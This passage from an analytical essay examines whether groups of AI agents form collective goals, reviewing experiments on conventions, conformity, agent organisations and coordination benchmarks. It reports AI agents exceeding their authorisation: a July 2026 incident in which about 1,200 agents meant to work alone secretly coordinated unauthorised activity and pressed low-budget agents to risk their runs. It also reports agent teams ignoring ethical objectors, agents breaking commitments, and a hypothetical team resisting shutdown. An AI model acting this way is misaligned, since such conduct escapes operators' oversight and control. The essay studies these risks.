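Any behaviour is optimal under a constant utility function, so even a stone can count as perfectly rational. Both formal approaches exclude this case. With a constant utility, P_β equals 1/n for every β, so the MEG score is zero. Jørgensen and colleagues require a non-trivial agent to have different policies in at least two contexts.

Goals invented to fit known behaviour are harder to exclude. Dennett raised this problem himself, using the example of the lectern in his lecture room, which behaves like a rational agent that believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants above all to stay there. He answers that we already knew the lectern would stay put and made up its beliefs to match, so we learn nothing new from the intentional stance.

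The MEG score gives the same answer only if we describe the lectern sensibly. If staying put is its one option, then n = 1 and the score is zero. If we also list walking out of the room as an option, the goal of staying put predicts the lectern's behavior perfectly, and the lectern scores a full bit per decision. We can give any predictable system a high score in a similar way by treating its own actions as its goal. MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge this and recommend measuring goals over outcomes in the world instead of over what the system does. For example, we learn something from finding that a coding team keeps the merge count near fifty, but nothing from saying that its goal is to make exactly the changes it made.

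### Which cheese does the mouse want?

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, argue that no one can measure goal-directedness objectively, partly because we can always describe a goal more precisely. A mouse that runs towards some cheese might want that piece or any piece, and all of the cheese or only the protein. It might or might not still run if it had to wait until tomorrow to eat. Similarly, the coding team might want fifty merges every day, fifty on weekdays, or fifty until its contract ends.

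Experiments can answer some of these questions. We can swap the cheese for another piece, or see what the team does at the weekend. There will always be finer distinctions that nobody has tested, but the same is true of people. Dennett imagines a customer who orders baked beans. When the waiter asks how many, the customer has no number in mind but still wants beans. A goal may therefore have no uniquely correct description, but that doesn't make all descriptions equally good.

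Rajcic and Søgaard also consider a mouse that searches a grid with no cheese in it. Nothing the mouse does can affect whether it gets cheese, so it scores zero for wanting cheese no matter how hard it searches. Scheffler's cat at the empty mousehole raises the same problem. MacDermott and colleagues anticipate this objection, arguing that their score measures evidence and that a lack of evidence for a goal does not show that the goal is absent. This is a fair reply, but it means a company should not treat a low score as proof that a team is harmless.

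Groups add a further difficulty, because what one mouse should do depends on what a second will do, which depends in turn on what the first will do. Rajcic and Søgaard argue that the calculations quickly become intractable as the number of possible decisions grows. Jørgensen and colleagues avoid these chains of reasoning by looking only at equilibria, where everyone's behaviour already fits everyone else's. Their code handles the thousand voters in a few minutes on a laptop, but only because the voters' preferences are so simple. An equilibrium model also leaves out groups that never settle, such as agents that keep adjusting to one another in cycles.

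Looking inside the agents may not help either. Rajcic and Søgaard trained up to 1,000 simple neural networks, each on one of two tasks, and then trained other programs to tell from a network's raw weights which task it had learned. These programs did no better than chance. The result is a reason not to assume that each goal leaves a recognisable mark in the weights. It is weak evidence that nothing inside a network would reveal its goal, because the networks were very simple and other methods look at a network's activity while it works instead of at its weights.

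Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that a score measures only how well a certain kind of model fits a system. They would prefer to put agents in realistic simulations and watch how goal-directed behaviour develops, though they accept that the scores can be useful. Simulation is a good proposal, but it does not replace the concept of a goal, because someone who watches a simulated team return to fifty merges still needs a standard for deciding whether the team was pursuing that number.

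### Where to draw the lines

Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, reach a similar conclusion by taking agency apart. In the account they start from, an agent has a boundary, is the source of its own actions, has a goal, and adapts what it does to reach that goal. They argue that each of these depends on a choice by the observer:

- *The boundary.* Niels Bohr gave the example of a person holding a stick, which may count as part of the person for some activities. The coding team may or may not include the tool that runs its tests.
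- *The source of action.* Whether an action originates inside a system can depend on which variables the observer includes in the causal model.
- *The goal.* A broken thermostat that always sets the room to twenty degrees can count as having the goal of setting it to twenty. The observer needs some principle for dismissing such goals.
- *Adaptation.* A program with a fixed rule for every input may count as adaptive because its output changes with the input, or as not adaptive because its rule never changes.

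The last choice matters for language models. A model's weights normally stay the same while it works, but it can read that the company has changed the rules and then act differently. We can count the announcement as one more input to a policy that has stayed fixed, or as a change of context to which the model has responded. The theorem that rules out collective agents would apply to a team of such models only under the first description.

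*Agency Is Frame-Dependent* makes a philosophical argument and leaves a formal proof for later. *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* (2026) objects that frame-dependence would make agency a feature of the observer's perspective rather than an objective feature of the system. It instead looks for a kind of information processing that only agents have.

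The objection confuses dependence on the observer's choices with dependence on the observer's opinion. A passenger walking down the aisle of a train has one speed relative to the train and another relative to the track, but an observer who has chosen between these can still get the speed wrong. In the same way, once we have fixed the boundary, the options and the outcomes, the team's score is a matter of fact. Abel and colleagues call the observer's choices arbitrary, which seems too strong when the observer has a practical purpose. A company that wants to know what it would have to switch off should draw the boundary around things it can switch off. It should also try several boundaries, since a goal that appears only when the company leaves out the planner may be the planner's.

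### Is it enough to be useful to someone?

Dennett holds that we are free to adopt the intentional stance or not, but that the facts about how well it works are "perfectly objective". This is his reply to the concern that, if a goal is just a useful way of describing something, whether a team has one might depend on the observer. The Martian physicist has no use for goals, for example, while a child may find it useful to say that the moon is following the car.

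*Real Patterns* (Dennett, 1991) makes this more precise with a picture of 900 black and white dots. We can always transmit the picture by listing every dot, which takes 900 bits. If it consists of black and white bars with a few stray dots, we can use fewer bits by describing the bars and listing the exceptions. A pattern is real if some description of the data is shorter than the full list, whether or not anyone has thought of that description. Usefulness in this sense therefore does not depend on any particular observer.

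He applies the idea to the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off according to one simple rule. In principle, someone could build a chess computer in this grid out of about ten trillion cells. Anyone who applied the rule to every cell could predict exactly what the grid would do. But someone who realised it was playing chess could predict much of this with a tiny fraction of the effort, by looking for a good move.

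An example from Dennett suggests that a group can have a goal even if we can predict everything it does from its members. He imagines a Martian who can predict every movement of a stockbroker's fingers as the broker orders 500 shares. According to Dennett, the Martian misses that countless other movements, or another broker, would have had the same effect on the market. Someone who could predict every message in a coding team might similarly fail to notice that the team would have reached fifty merges by another route if the first had failed.

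Someone who claims that a team has a particular goal should be able to predict what the team will do better than someone who knows only the members' individual instructions and habits. Dennett applies the same test to astrology, noting that nobody has become rich by betting on the patterns astrologers claim to see in human affairs.

Engel (1995), in *Le « patternalisme » de Dennett*, objects that this notion of a pattern is too weak to show that minds are real, and that Dennett avoids explaining how beliefs and desires relate to the physical level. Causal abstraction provides part of the missing explanation, at least for groups, by requiring that each intervention on the members have the effect that the description of the group predicts. This is much more demanding than requiring the description to briefly summarize what the group has done so far.

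Dennett accepts a consequence that is awkward for AI safety. Two observers may describe the same person's beliefs and desires differently and both predict well enough to profit from bets, yet disagree about something as grave as whether the person will commit suicide. Dennett thinks there may be no further fact about which description was right, even after the event, because each observer can treat a few failures as noise.

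A good overall record of prediction is therefore not enough when some predictions matter far more than others. Suppose one observer thinks that the coding team wants fifty merges a day, and another thinks that it wants to keep all its agents running. Both may predict the team's behavior correctly in nearly every ordinary week. But if the company plans to shut down half of the agents, the first observer will expect the rest to speed up, and the second will expect the team to resist the shutdown. The company should test a shutdown on a copy of the team before it trusts either description.

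## What groups of AI agents have been observed to do

Most experimental results that seem to show a group of language models having a goal its members lack are evidence of something weaker. For example, if coding agents have no preference between indenting with tabs and with spaces, but nine out of ten teams of these agents settle on tabs, the teams have a *collective bias*, meaning that they favour an option more than their members do on their own. If a team that has settled on tabs keeps using them, it has a *collective tendency*, meaning that it moves towards a particular state or stays in it. To have a *collective goal*, the team would also have to get back to tabs by another route when someone blocked the usual one, and the agents' separate goals would have to be insufficient to explain why.

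### A convention that no agent preferred

Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024), in *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations*, studied how a group of language models comes to agree on a name. Each group had 24 copies of one model, which played a game in randomly chosen pairs. Both agents in a pair picked a name from a list of ten letters, and each gained 100 points if their choices matched and lost 50 if they did not. An agent could see its last five games, but its instructions did not mention that it belonged to a group, and nothing rewarded the group as a whole for agreeing.

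Ashery and colleagues tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet and three versions of Llama. Groups of each model still came to use a single letter, in most cases within about fifteen rounds. Groups of 200 agents also agreed on one letter.

Some letters won far more often than others, even when the agents had picked all ten about equally often in their first game. To find out why, the researchers cut the list to two letters, Q and M. In 10,000 trials, Llama 3.1 agents with no memory of earlier games chose M 50.8% of the time, which is statistically indistinguishable from chance. By their third game they chose it 56.3% of the time.

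The difference came from how the agents reacted to failure. After two failures, an agent that had just played Q against its partner's M switched to M 85% of the time, while an agent that had just played M against its partner's Q switched to Q only 45% of the time. This made later partners more likely to meet an M, and the imbalance grew until the whole group used M.

This is a collective bias because asking single agents for their first choice would not reveal it. It still comes from the individual agents, and an investigator could find it by showing one agent a series of invented histories.

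Once a group had agreed on a letter, Ashery and colleagues added agents that always used the other one. In one case, about 2% of the group was enough to overturn the convention, which in a group of 48 means a single agent. In another, it took 67%. Each agent is only trying to match its next partner, which explains both why a group can keep its letter against so much opposition, as if defending it, and why it eventually gives the letter up.

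### More agents, less luck

*Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, a follow-up involving three of the same researchers, covered four models and eleven pairs of words. With two words and a memory of five games, an agent can have 1,365 different histories. The researchers recorded how likely each model was to choose each word after each history, then used these probabilities to simulate groups far too large to run directly.

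A small group can settle on a word because of a few chance matches early on. Chance matters less as the group grows. When GPT-4o agents had to agree on either "White" or "African", the share of runs that ended in "African" rose from 63% to 72%, 98% and finally 100% as group size increased. The size at which the outcome became certain ranged from two agents to about ten thousand, depending on the model and the words.

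Similar individual preferences can also lead to opposite results. Agents of all four models had nearly the same initial leaning between "her" and "his", but groups of Qwen and Phi agents settled on "her", and groups of GPT and Llama agents on "his".

For very large groups, the researchers derived an equation for how the mix of histories changes. Let x_k be the fraction of agents with history k, and let P_k(i, j) be the probability that an agent with history i will have history k after playing an agent with history j. Then

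dx_k/dt = −x_k + Σ_i Σ_j x_i x_j P_k(i, j).

Everything on the right describes agents meeting in pairs. Someone who knows how each agent responds to each history can therefore work out what the group will do without any further facts about a group goal. The simulated agents also draw their choices from a stored table, so their policies are fixed. Under the assumptions of Jørgensen and colleagues, fixed policies of this kind rule out all but trivial collective agency.

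### Groups that stay where they are pushed

The agents in the naming game earned points for agreeing. In *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies* (2026), De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues studied agents that earned no points. Each group had 50 agents, each of which supported one of two opposing opinions. One agent at a time saw a list of what all the others supported and chose an opinion. It had no memory, even of its own previous opinion. The researchers tried this with nine models and 100 pairs of opinions.

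Let m be the balance of opinion in the group, which is 1 if everyone supports A, −1 if everyone supports B and 0 if the group is evenly split. For almost all models and topics, the probability that an agent chooses A was close to

P(A) = ½{1 + tanh[β(m + h)]}.

The function tanh rises smoothly from −1 to 1. The number β measures how strongly the agent follows the majority, and h measures its own leaning towards A.

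Suppose that β is 2 and h is 0.1. If the group is evenly split, an agent chooses A 60% of the time. If 95% of the group supports B, it chooses A only 4% of the time. A group that starts out almost unanimous for B will therefore stay there, with about 48 of its 50 agents supporting an opinion that each of them slightly disfavours. This can happen when β is greater than 1 and the size of h is less than

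√(1 − 1/β) − (1/β) artanh √(1 − 1/β).

For β = 2 the limit is 0.27. If h were 0.4, the agents' own leaning would bring the group back to A.

For Gemma 3 27B, more than 60% of the opinion pairs fell within the limit, compared with about 60% for Gemini and about 30% for ChatGPT. De Marzo and colleagues call a group stuck in this way "misaligned", meaning only that it holds the opposite of the opinion it would reach from an even split, even if the choice is just between tea and coffee.

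The researchers also disturbed the groups by adding stubborn agents that never changed their opinion, then removing them. In one experiment, 35 stubborn agents moved a group from supporting "gender self-identification" to supporting "biological sex classification", and the group kept its new opinion after the stubborn agents were removed. In another, 225 stubborn agents opposed a group that supported renewable energy, and the group returned to its original opinion after they were removed.

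The group that returned showed persistence, but its agents leaned strongly towards renewable energy to begin with, so their individual leanings explain the return. The group that did not return is more surprising, because it shows that two groups of identical agents can hold opposite opinions depending on what happened to them earlier. No agent remembers those events, which affect the group only through what the agents currently support.

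That is a clear case of a collective tendency, but it looks less like a goal the longer one watches. These groups defend whichever opinion they hold, and after a hard enough push they defend the opposite one. A thermostat set to twenty degrees, by contrast, still heats the room to twenty after someone has kept it cold all night.

### Organisations that lose an objection

The opinions in the experiments above had no consequences. In *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave groups of AI agents realistic work in which doing the job well conflicted with behaving ethically. In ten tasks, an AI consultancy wrote a proposal for a client, such as a bank that wanted higher profits. Each of these tasks was based on a case in which a US federal agency had acted against a company for harming people. In two others, a team of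 coding agents built a program. One program recommended news articles, and false stories attracted more views. The other decided which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and treating a patient cost eight times as much as sending one home.

The researchers gave the same tasks to single agents. With Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.1, the organisations scored higher on business results and lower on ethics. For the proposals, the ethics score measured how well they fitted Anthropic's published principles for the model on a scale from 1 to 7, and single agents scored 2.92 points higher. Single agents also refused more tasks, and a refusal earned a perfect ethics score, but the gap was still 2.27 points when the researchers excluded refusals. People who rated 74 of the proposals without knowing which kind of system wrote them also found a gap.

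Dividing up the work seems to have caused part of the problem. Single agents, which saw the whole task, always considered the ethics of a proposal, but agents with a narrow job, such as making financial projections, usually did not. Some agents objected, but their colleagues ignored their emails and then stopped writing to them. In one run of the news task, an agent approved a colleague's plan to maximise misinformation, even though it had written a more balanced ranking program itself.

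The researchers had supplied the business goal, and the organisation lost a limit on how to pursue it. A manager who forgets to pass on a safety rule can cause the same loss without anyone wanting to break the rule. Taking the intentional stance, and saying that the organisation cared more about profit than its members did, would still predict many of its proposals.

The two explanations predict different results if every agent's instructions repeat the ethical requirements. If the requirements were merely getting lost, the proposals should improve, whereas an organisation with a goal of putting profit first should look for a way round them. Shen and colleagues found that adding review alone did not close the gap. This may not show persistence, because reviewers in their transcripts tended to run existing tests and approve the work, so the extra review may never have been an obstacle.

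The gap also depended on the model. The table shows the difference in ethics score (on a scale from 0 to 1) between organisations and single agents for Opus 4.1 and its successor.

| Task | Opus 4.1 | Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | −0.483 | −0.045 |
| News recommendations | −0.142 | −0.142 |
| Sepsis treatment | −0.154 | −0.007 |

The researchers found no general gap with two GPT models. Changing the organisation's structure, however, made little difference in a sample of 90 consultancies. These results suggest that much of the problem comes from how individual models treat narrow assignments and dissenting colleagues. Still, the tendency appears only when the models work together, so testing one agent on the whole task would not reveal it.

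The treatment of objectors comes closest to something the organisation does as a whole. Agents that object drop out of the correspondence, so the final proposal draws on the opinions of those that remain. This resembles Garson's differential retention, with all the filtering done within a single project. It can explain why an organisation ends up with a plan that several of its members opposed, even if no agent set out to silence them.

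### Information that no single agent carries

Suppose two agents each write down 0 or 1 at random, and a light comes on if the numbers differ. Neither number alone helps predict the light, but the two together determine whether it comes on. Information that several parts carry only jointly is *synergistic*. If the agents always wrote the same number, either number would reveal the other, and their information would be *redundant*.

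In *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models*, Christoph Riedl looked for synergy in a guessing game. Ten agents each name a number, and the numbers have to add up to a hidden target. The agents cannot see one another's guesses and do not know how many agents are playing. After each round they learn only whether the total was too high or too low. If they all correct in the same way, the total swings too far in the other direction, so to succeed they have to respond differently from one another.

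Let V_t be the group's error in round t and X_k,t the guess of agent k, measured from an equal share of the target. Let I(a; b) be the number of bits that knowing a reveals about b. One of Riedl's tests uses the score

S = I(V_t; V_t+1) − Σ_k I(X_k,t; V_t+1).

A positive score means that the group's current error gives more information about its next error than the sum of what each agent's guess gives separately.

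Riedl ran 600 groups of GPT-4.1 agents. In a third of the groups, the agents received plain instructions; in another third, each agent also had a personality; and in the rest, agents had personalities and an instruction to think about what the other agents might do. The evidence of synergy was strong in all three conditions when the groups were pooled. It was weak in single groups, since only about 3.5% passed a test that 5% would be expected to pass by chance.

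Only the groups told to think about the other agents coordinated stably, in the sense that the current guesses of three agents helped predict the group's next error. Riedl describes these groups as integrated and goal-directed. However, they did not find the target significantly more often than the other groups, and their goal came from the instructions. The experiment therefore shows that a prompt can change how a group pursues an assigned goal. Riedl adds that synergy does not imply sophisticated thinking, since it also occurs in much simpler systems.

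*Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* (Riedl and Rosas, 2026) proposes that a system's behaviour should count as emergent only if it carries synergistic information about the outcomes that matter. This would make many loose claims about groups testable, but it is a poor guide to whether a group has a goal. Riedl and Rosas point out that redundant information makes a system robust, while synergy can disappear when a single part fails. A coding team whose members can all take over from one another has plenty of redundancy and may recover well when the company withdraws a coder, whereas a team with a high synergy score may depend on every member and collapse. In Riedl's data, neither synergy nor redundancy alone predicted success, but groups that had both did better.

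### Two coders who do worse than one

*CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a pair of agents could manage a small shared job, as one would expect if agents that work together readily became a larger agent. Each of its 652 programming tasks called for two compatible features that usually affected the same code. Either one agent built both features, or two agents built one each and could message each other at any time.

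With GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, the pairs succeeded on about 25% of the tasks, roughly half as often as a single agent. Messages helped the agents avoid conflicting edits but did not raise their success rate. Agents left questions unanswered, made claims about their code that their partners could not check, and broke explicit promises. Only a few pairs divided the work well or negotiated.

Although these pairs had compatible tasks and a way to talk, they did not reliably act on the commitments they made, as a group agent must. *Emergence, Asymmetry, and Value in AI Networks* (2026) found that asking 25 agents to act together on a shared digital canvas was not enough either. Each agent drew an elaborate picture and explained it at length, but the canvas as a whole was a jumble. Appointing a leader may not help much, since *When Agents Coordinate* (2026) reports that naming one coding agent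 as the leader created no real structure in the team.

Some later results are much better. *Relic* (2026) tested Claude Opus 4.6 on 47 of the CooperBench tasks. A single agent completed 26, an ordinary pair completed 13, and a pair that organised its work in a new way completed 28. In *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators* (2026), the most capable agents also cooperated well in several games with partners they had not practised with, although weaker models did worse. Adding agents can still lower performance. In *CoCoBench* (2026), which tests teams on simulated physical tasks, average success across models fell from 48.8% with two agents to 43.1% with four, though the strongest models stayed fairly steady.

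*How Much Coordination Gain Is Real?* (2026) found that the gains from teamwork claimed for seven of ten recent designs were smaller than the differences that can arise by chance on a standard test. Even a real gain would show only that a group of agents had become better at pursuing other people's goals, which leaves open whether the group could acquire a goal of its own.

### Which groups did anyone disturb?

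Apart from the experiments with stubborn agents, few have disturbed a working group and measured its recovery. In *Evaluating Cooperative Resilience in Multiagent Systems* (2025), groups of people and groups of language models shared a supply of apples. The researchers introduced disruptions, including a bot that harvested more than the supply could sustain, and measured how far each group's welfare fell and how quickly it recovered. The human groups coped better throughout. The AI groups did better when their members could send messages, perhaps because the agents then kept the bot away from the apples.

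Keeping the bot away is the kind of compensation one looks for when testing whether a group has a goal. But every agent wants apples for itself, so one would still need to show that the agents protect the common supply when they gain nothing by it.

*Leadership as Coordination Control* (2026) examined how teams recover from their own mistakes rather than from outside disturbance. One type of three-agent team reached the right answer in 49 of the 172 cases where most of its members began with the wrong one. The same process also turned some correct majorities into wrong ones.

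The table sets out what the main experiments did and what they would need to add before they could show a collective goal.

| Experiment | Disturbance | Response | Missing test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ashery and colleagues | Agents that always use the other letter | The convention holds or flips | Remove those agents again |
| *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* | None | None measured | Change some agents' habits after the group agrees |
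| De Marzo and colleagues | Stubborn agents, later removed | One group returns, another does not | Give the group a second way to restore its opinion |
| Shen and colleagues | Added review | The ethics gap remains | Use reviewers that really do reject harmful plans |
| *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models* | None | None measured | Silence an agent or move the target during the game |
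| Khatua and colleagues | None | None measured | Withdraw one agent halfway through |
| *Evaluating Cooperative Resilience in Multiagent Systems* | Disruptions to a shared supply | Welfare partly recovers | Separate the common supply from each agent's own interest |

Some of these groups could not have passed a full test because their environments were too simple. An agent that can only choose between two letters has no second route if the first is blocked. The consultancies and coding teams had many routes, but nobody blocked one to see whether they would find another. Jørgensen and colleagues suggest using their comparison of models to detect goals in networks of language models, but none of these experiments has done so.

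### The July 2026 incident

In July 2026, about 1,200 AI agents that OpenAI had meant to work alone coordinated on unauthorised activity. Grinbaum analyses how they organised themselves, drawing on an investigation by METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study the risks of advanced AI.

The agents took on different roles. One passed a file of its accumulated work to another, which became an important coordinator and assigned many tasks. That agent wanted others to delegate too, and many did. Other coordinators also emerged, and Grinbaum warns against treating any one of them as the leader whose plan explains everything.

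The agents also developed conventions, such as agreed words for claiming ownership, pausing an operation or vetoing it. Later agents learned these conventions from earlier messages. When an agent dropped out, others could take over its projects and still follow the same conventions.

Some agents risked ending their own runs to produce information useful to others in the group. Recruiters looked for agents with little computing budget left and pressed them to volunteer. One agent agreed, wrote in its reasoning "We should obey collective", and then tried to put off taking part. After another agent reminded it of its commitment, it decided to go ahead.

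Grinbaum calls the resulting social order "the Board". The agents created it through their messages, and it then constrained them as if it had come from outside. In Grinbaum's view it still had "less than corporate agency", and no one could hold it responsible as a whole.

A simpler explanation is that many agents wanted the same thing. They came from the same set of tests, and a stuck agent has an obvious reason to seek help. *Replication of Agentic Security Events* (2026) reproduced this first step with individual agents, which asked others for help when they could not finish a task. *OpenAI-HuggingFace* (2026) found that agents asked for help much more often when given one additional line saying that they had been trained to collaborate. A habit of individual agents could therefore have started the episode.

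Common aims can also produce a lot of organisation. *The Crowd in the Machine* (2026) compares the agents to people in a disaster who have lost their usual means of communication. These people find whatever channel still works and use it to improvise roles and rules. They may all want to rescue their neighbours, but we need not suppose that the crowd has a further goal of its own.

It is harder to explain in this way why agents put their own runs at risk for the others, since an agent that cared only about finishing its own task would not do so. The simple explanation could still hold if the agents also cared about one another's success, perhaps because of their training, or if those with little budget left had little to lose. But even then, it does not easily explain why the agent that hesitated changed course when reminded of its promise. Predicting what that agent would do required knowing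 about a commitment between agents as well as the task it had started with.

Grinbaum is therefore right that a list of separate agents and their tasks leaves something out, mainly how the agents were organised, including who would do which job and which promises they would keep. Grinbaum compares the Board's independence to that of queues and markets, which exist only through individuals but still constrain them. The comparison is apt, but it also shows the limits of the argument, because a queue has no goal, even though the people in it can appeal to its rules and will often wait their turn when doing so puts them at a disadvantage.

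The evidence also calls for caution because, as Grinbaum notes, an agent's written reasoning may not reveal what caused its behaviour. The record was so large that AI systems did much of the selecting, and it is unclear how typical the quoted exchanges are. Good organisation also did not guarantee good judgement. *The Crowd in the Machine* reports that the agents organised themselves around a mistaken belief about how someone would judge their work.

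The best sign of a collective goal would be that the projects continued after the agents that began them had gone. Some did, but the agents that took them over came from the same tests and probably had much the same aims, so the simple explanation predicts this too. To distinguish between the two explanations, an investigator could recreate such a group in a sealed simulation and gradually replace its members, as in the test of a team's commitments, but with agents that have a different task and no stake in the old one. If the newcomers read the group's messages and go back to their own work, the project belonged to the agents that started it. If they take up the project and find ways around obstacles, the simple explanation fails.

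## What to align when the system is larger than one model

A system of AI agents can do harm without having a harmful goal, or any goal at all. After an incident like the one in July 2026, a company that overlooks this may retrain or replace agents that were doing what their owners wanted, and then see the same harm happen again.

### Two faithful agents and a slow database

Suppose companies A and B each have an AI agent that collects information from a database they share. An agent can send queries at a moderate rate or flood the database with them. Flooding gets the agent's owner more data but slows the database down for the other company. The table gives the daily profits of A and B, in that order, in thousands of pounds.

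| A's agent | B's agent | Profits without a fine | Profits with a fine of 3 for flooding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate | Moderate | 3 and 3 | 3 and 3 |
| Floods | Moderate | 5 and 0 | 2 and 0 |
| Moderate | Floods | 0 and 5 | 0 and 2 |
| Floods | Floods | 1 and 1 | −2 and −2 |

Without a fine, A's agent earns more by flooding, no matter what B's agent does. It gets 5 instead of 3 if B's agent is moderate, and 1 instead of 0 if B's agent floods. B's agent is in the same position, so both flood, and each company earns 1 instead of the 3 it would have earned if both agents had been moderate. Game theorists call this a *prisoner's dilemma*. Both agents serve their owners faithfully, but nobody is aiming for this outcome.

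If the database operator fines an agent 3 for flooding, each agent does better by being moderate, whatever the other does, so both switch and the problem ends. A fine of 1.5 would be too small, because each agent would still flood whenever it expected the other to be moderate.

If the two agents together had the goal of keeping the database slow, they would respond to the fine by looking for another way to slow it down, such as uploading millions of junk records. Their response therefore helps distinguish a harmful goal from a harmful result that nobody wanted.

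If A's agent dodged the fine by spreading its queries over ten accounts, that would only show that it is still trying to earn more for A. The operator would have much better evidence that the pair has a goal if the two agents kept slowing the database in new ways even when neither company gained from it.

### Processes that outlast their members

Replacing the agents would not have helped, because any other agent that served A faithfully would also have flooded the database. *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (Critch, 2021) describes processes like this, which continue whichever agents carry out the steps. One example is a group walking to a restaurant. If one person wanders off, the others keep going and the straggler catches up, and it hardly matters who walks in front. Persuading the whole group to eat elsewhere may even be easier than persuading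 one person to leave the group.

Critch's more worrying example is the "production web", a fictional network of automated companies. Software replaces managers first in one version and engineers first in another, but in both, companies that automate less fall behind. Eventually the network runs without people and uses up the land, water and oxygen they need. Critch attributes this to competitive pressure, which weeds out slow producers whoever they are. Thomas Krendl Gilbert, who contributed to the idea, recommends explaining such outcomes by market structure, such as monopolies, regulation or unions, rather than by what particular firms do.

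The production web would pass some tests for having a goal. If a government closed one company, others would take over its customers and the trend would continue. But Critch declines to call such processes agents, because he thinks doing so would confuse more than it would help. This seems right, since competition between companies explains why the trend recovers. If the competitive pressure eased, we would expect the trend to weaken rather than continue by other means.

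The story doesn't explain why each company's software, if it is faithful to the shareholders, wouldn't warn them that they are about to run out of air. One possible explanation is that boards of directors would give up the chance to hear such warnings. A board that insists on regular meetings with its automated chief executive may lose business to a board that doesn't, so each board tells its software to stop checking in, while wishing the other boards would keep their meetings. This is the database dilemma again, with oversight in place of moderate querying. It makes a gradual loss of oversight believable, but extinction is much harder to believe, because the boards would have to keep failing to agree even when their own lives were at stake.

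Critch recommends giving the agents strong preferences against pushing people aside and reducing the pressure to compete. These recommendations apply to different *alignment targets*, the things whose behaviour or goals we try to fit to human interests. The candidates include at least these four: each model, the rules between models, the group as an agent, and the human institutions around them.

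### Each model

Alignment work usually starts with the single model, for good reasons. A developer can train a model, test it before release and withdraw it if something goes wrong. Many failures in experiments with groups of agents also seem to come from how individual models behave, for example when they ignore another agent's objections. *Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) proposes regulating the interactions between agents, but still requires each agent to be aligned individually because the rules would not work well without reliable participants.

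The main objection is that aligned models can produce bad results together, as they did in the database example. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* points out that agents aligned with different people can still conflict if those people have different interests. Agents can also fail to coordinate when they share a goal, or collude when they are supposed to compete. Developers who test each model alone could miss all these problems. *From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract* (2026) likewise describes a gap between checking the safety of each agent and assuring the safety of the whole system.

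A developer might try to close the gap by training agents to care about everyone. If A's agent valued B's profits as much as A's, it would always be moderate, because that makes their combined profit 6 instead of 5 when B's agent is moderate, and 5 instead of 2 when B's agent floods. But A chooses which agent to use, and has a reason to switch to one that cares only about A, since it would earn 5 against a considerate opponent. Training agents to care about everyone would help, but something also has to stop owners from replacing them with selfish ones.

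### The rules between models

Tomašev and colleagues think that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do any task people routinely do, may first appear as a "patchwork" of more limited agents. In their example, one agent finds market news and company filings, another extracts the figures, a third analyses the trends, and a fourth coordinates them and writes the financial report. None of these agents could produce the report alone. Tomašev and colleagues propose focusing on the rules and incentives that govern how the agents in such a network interact.

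Tomašev and colleagues propose a fee for adding data to a shared database. An agent that adds something new would pay little, but one whose text is 95% redundant with the existing data would pay a high fee, because clutter makes searching slower and less accurate for everyone else. Economists call a charge that matches the harm to others a *Pigouvian tax*. The fine of 3 in the earlier example is the right size for one, since a moderate neighbour loses exactly 3 from flooding. Tomašev and colleagues would also require agents to put down a deposit before taking on risky work, and would have automatic "circuit breakers" slow or stop trading when activity rises suspiciously fast.

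Some researchers suggest that a group of agents may even be easier to govern than a single powerful AI, because regulators can watch the agents' transactions but can't easily see how one model reasons. That advantage applies only to transactions that go through a monitored channel. In the July 2026 incident, agents that were supposed to work alone found ways to communicate. There may also be no one who can set the rules. *Virtual Agent Economies* observes that an agent economy that arises unplanned and has no barriers around it is in practice the ordinary economy with AI agents taking part.

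The rules can also backfire if safety checks make an agent slower and more expensive, because careless agents will undercut it. Tomašev and colleagues want safety certificates to be valuable enough that certified agents can charge more, but they acknowledge that the risks of complex tasks are hard to estimate in advance. They also want people to approve important actions, although a capable system could submit far more requests than people can check.

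Incentives such as fines suit a system that resembles a market, but a group that is more like a firm, with a goal of its own, could treat a fine as just another obstacle to get around.

### The group as an agent

If a group does have a goal, it makes sense to try to change that goal directly, for example by editing the group's record of commitments or its procedure for revising them. Daniel Filan's interview *Understanding Agency with Jan Kulveit* explains why this may need new theory. Game theory describes how agents at the same level, such as two people or two countries, deal with one another, but Kulveit says nothing comparable describes how an agent relates to a larger agent it is part of.

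His example is a cult. Its members share its goals and approve of what they do for it, so a test that compared their goals with the cult's would find almost perfect agreement, even though the members have lost much of their ability to act for themselves. In a happy family, by contrast, belonging to the group makes each member more able to act. If the goals of a team of AI agents agree with those of its members, that could likewise mean either that the team serves them well or that it has made them obedient.

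Kulveit's *Hierarchical Agency* lists three requirements for a good theory: it should represent the group and its members as the same kind of mathematical object, give that object something like intentions, and be rich enough to describe real situations. Theories of voting do not meet the first requirement, because they take agents as input and produce only a decision. They also cannot easily express that a company wants its employees to be more loyal. Models of markets come closer, since traders affect prices and prices affect traders, but Kulveit thinks they can describe only a limited range of interactions.

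Richard Ngo's scale-free theory of agency (2025), which has a similar aim, treats an agent of any size, from part of a mind to a country, as a coalition of smaller agents that both compete and cooperate. The theory is still a sketch. Shallow Review's *Aligning what?* estimates that only the equivalent of five to ten full-time researchers work on such questions, including those who study how to align institutions, economies and cultures.

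There are other objections to this target besides the lack of a theory. Few groups of AI agents are known to have goals of their own, so a company that treats every group as an agent will often try to change a goal that does not exist. It might, for instance, try to reform the "values" of the two database agents when a fine would be enough. Giving a loose group a permanent memory, a common goal and a way to resolve its disagreements could also create the powerful agent that people feared.

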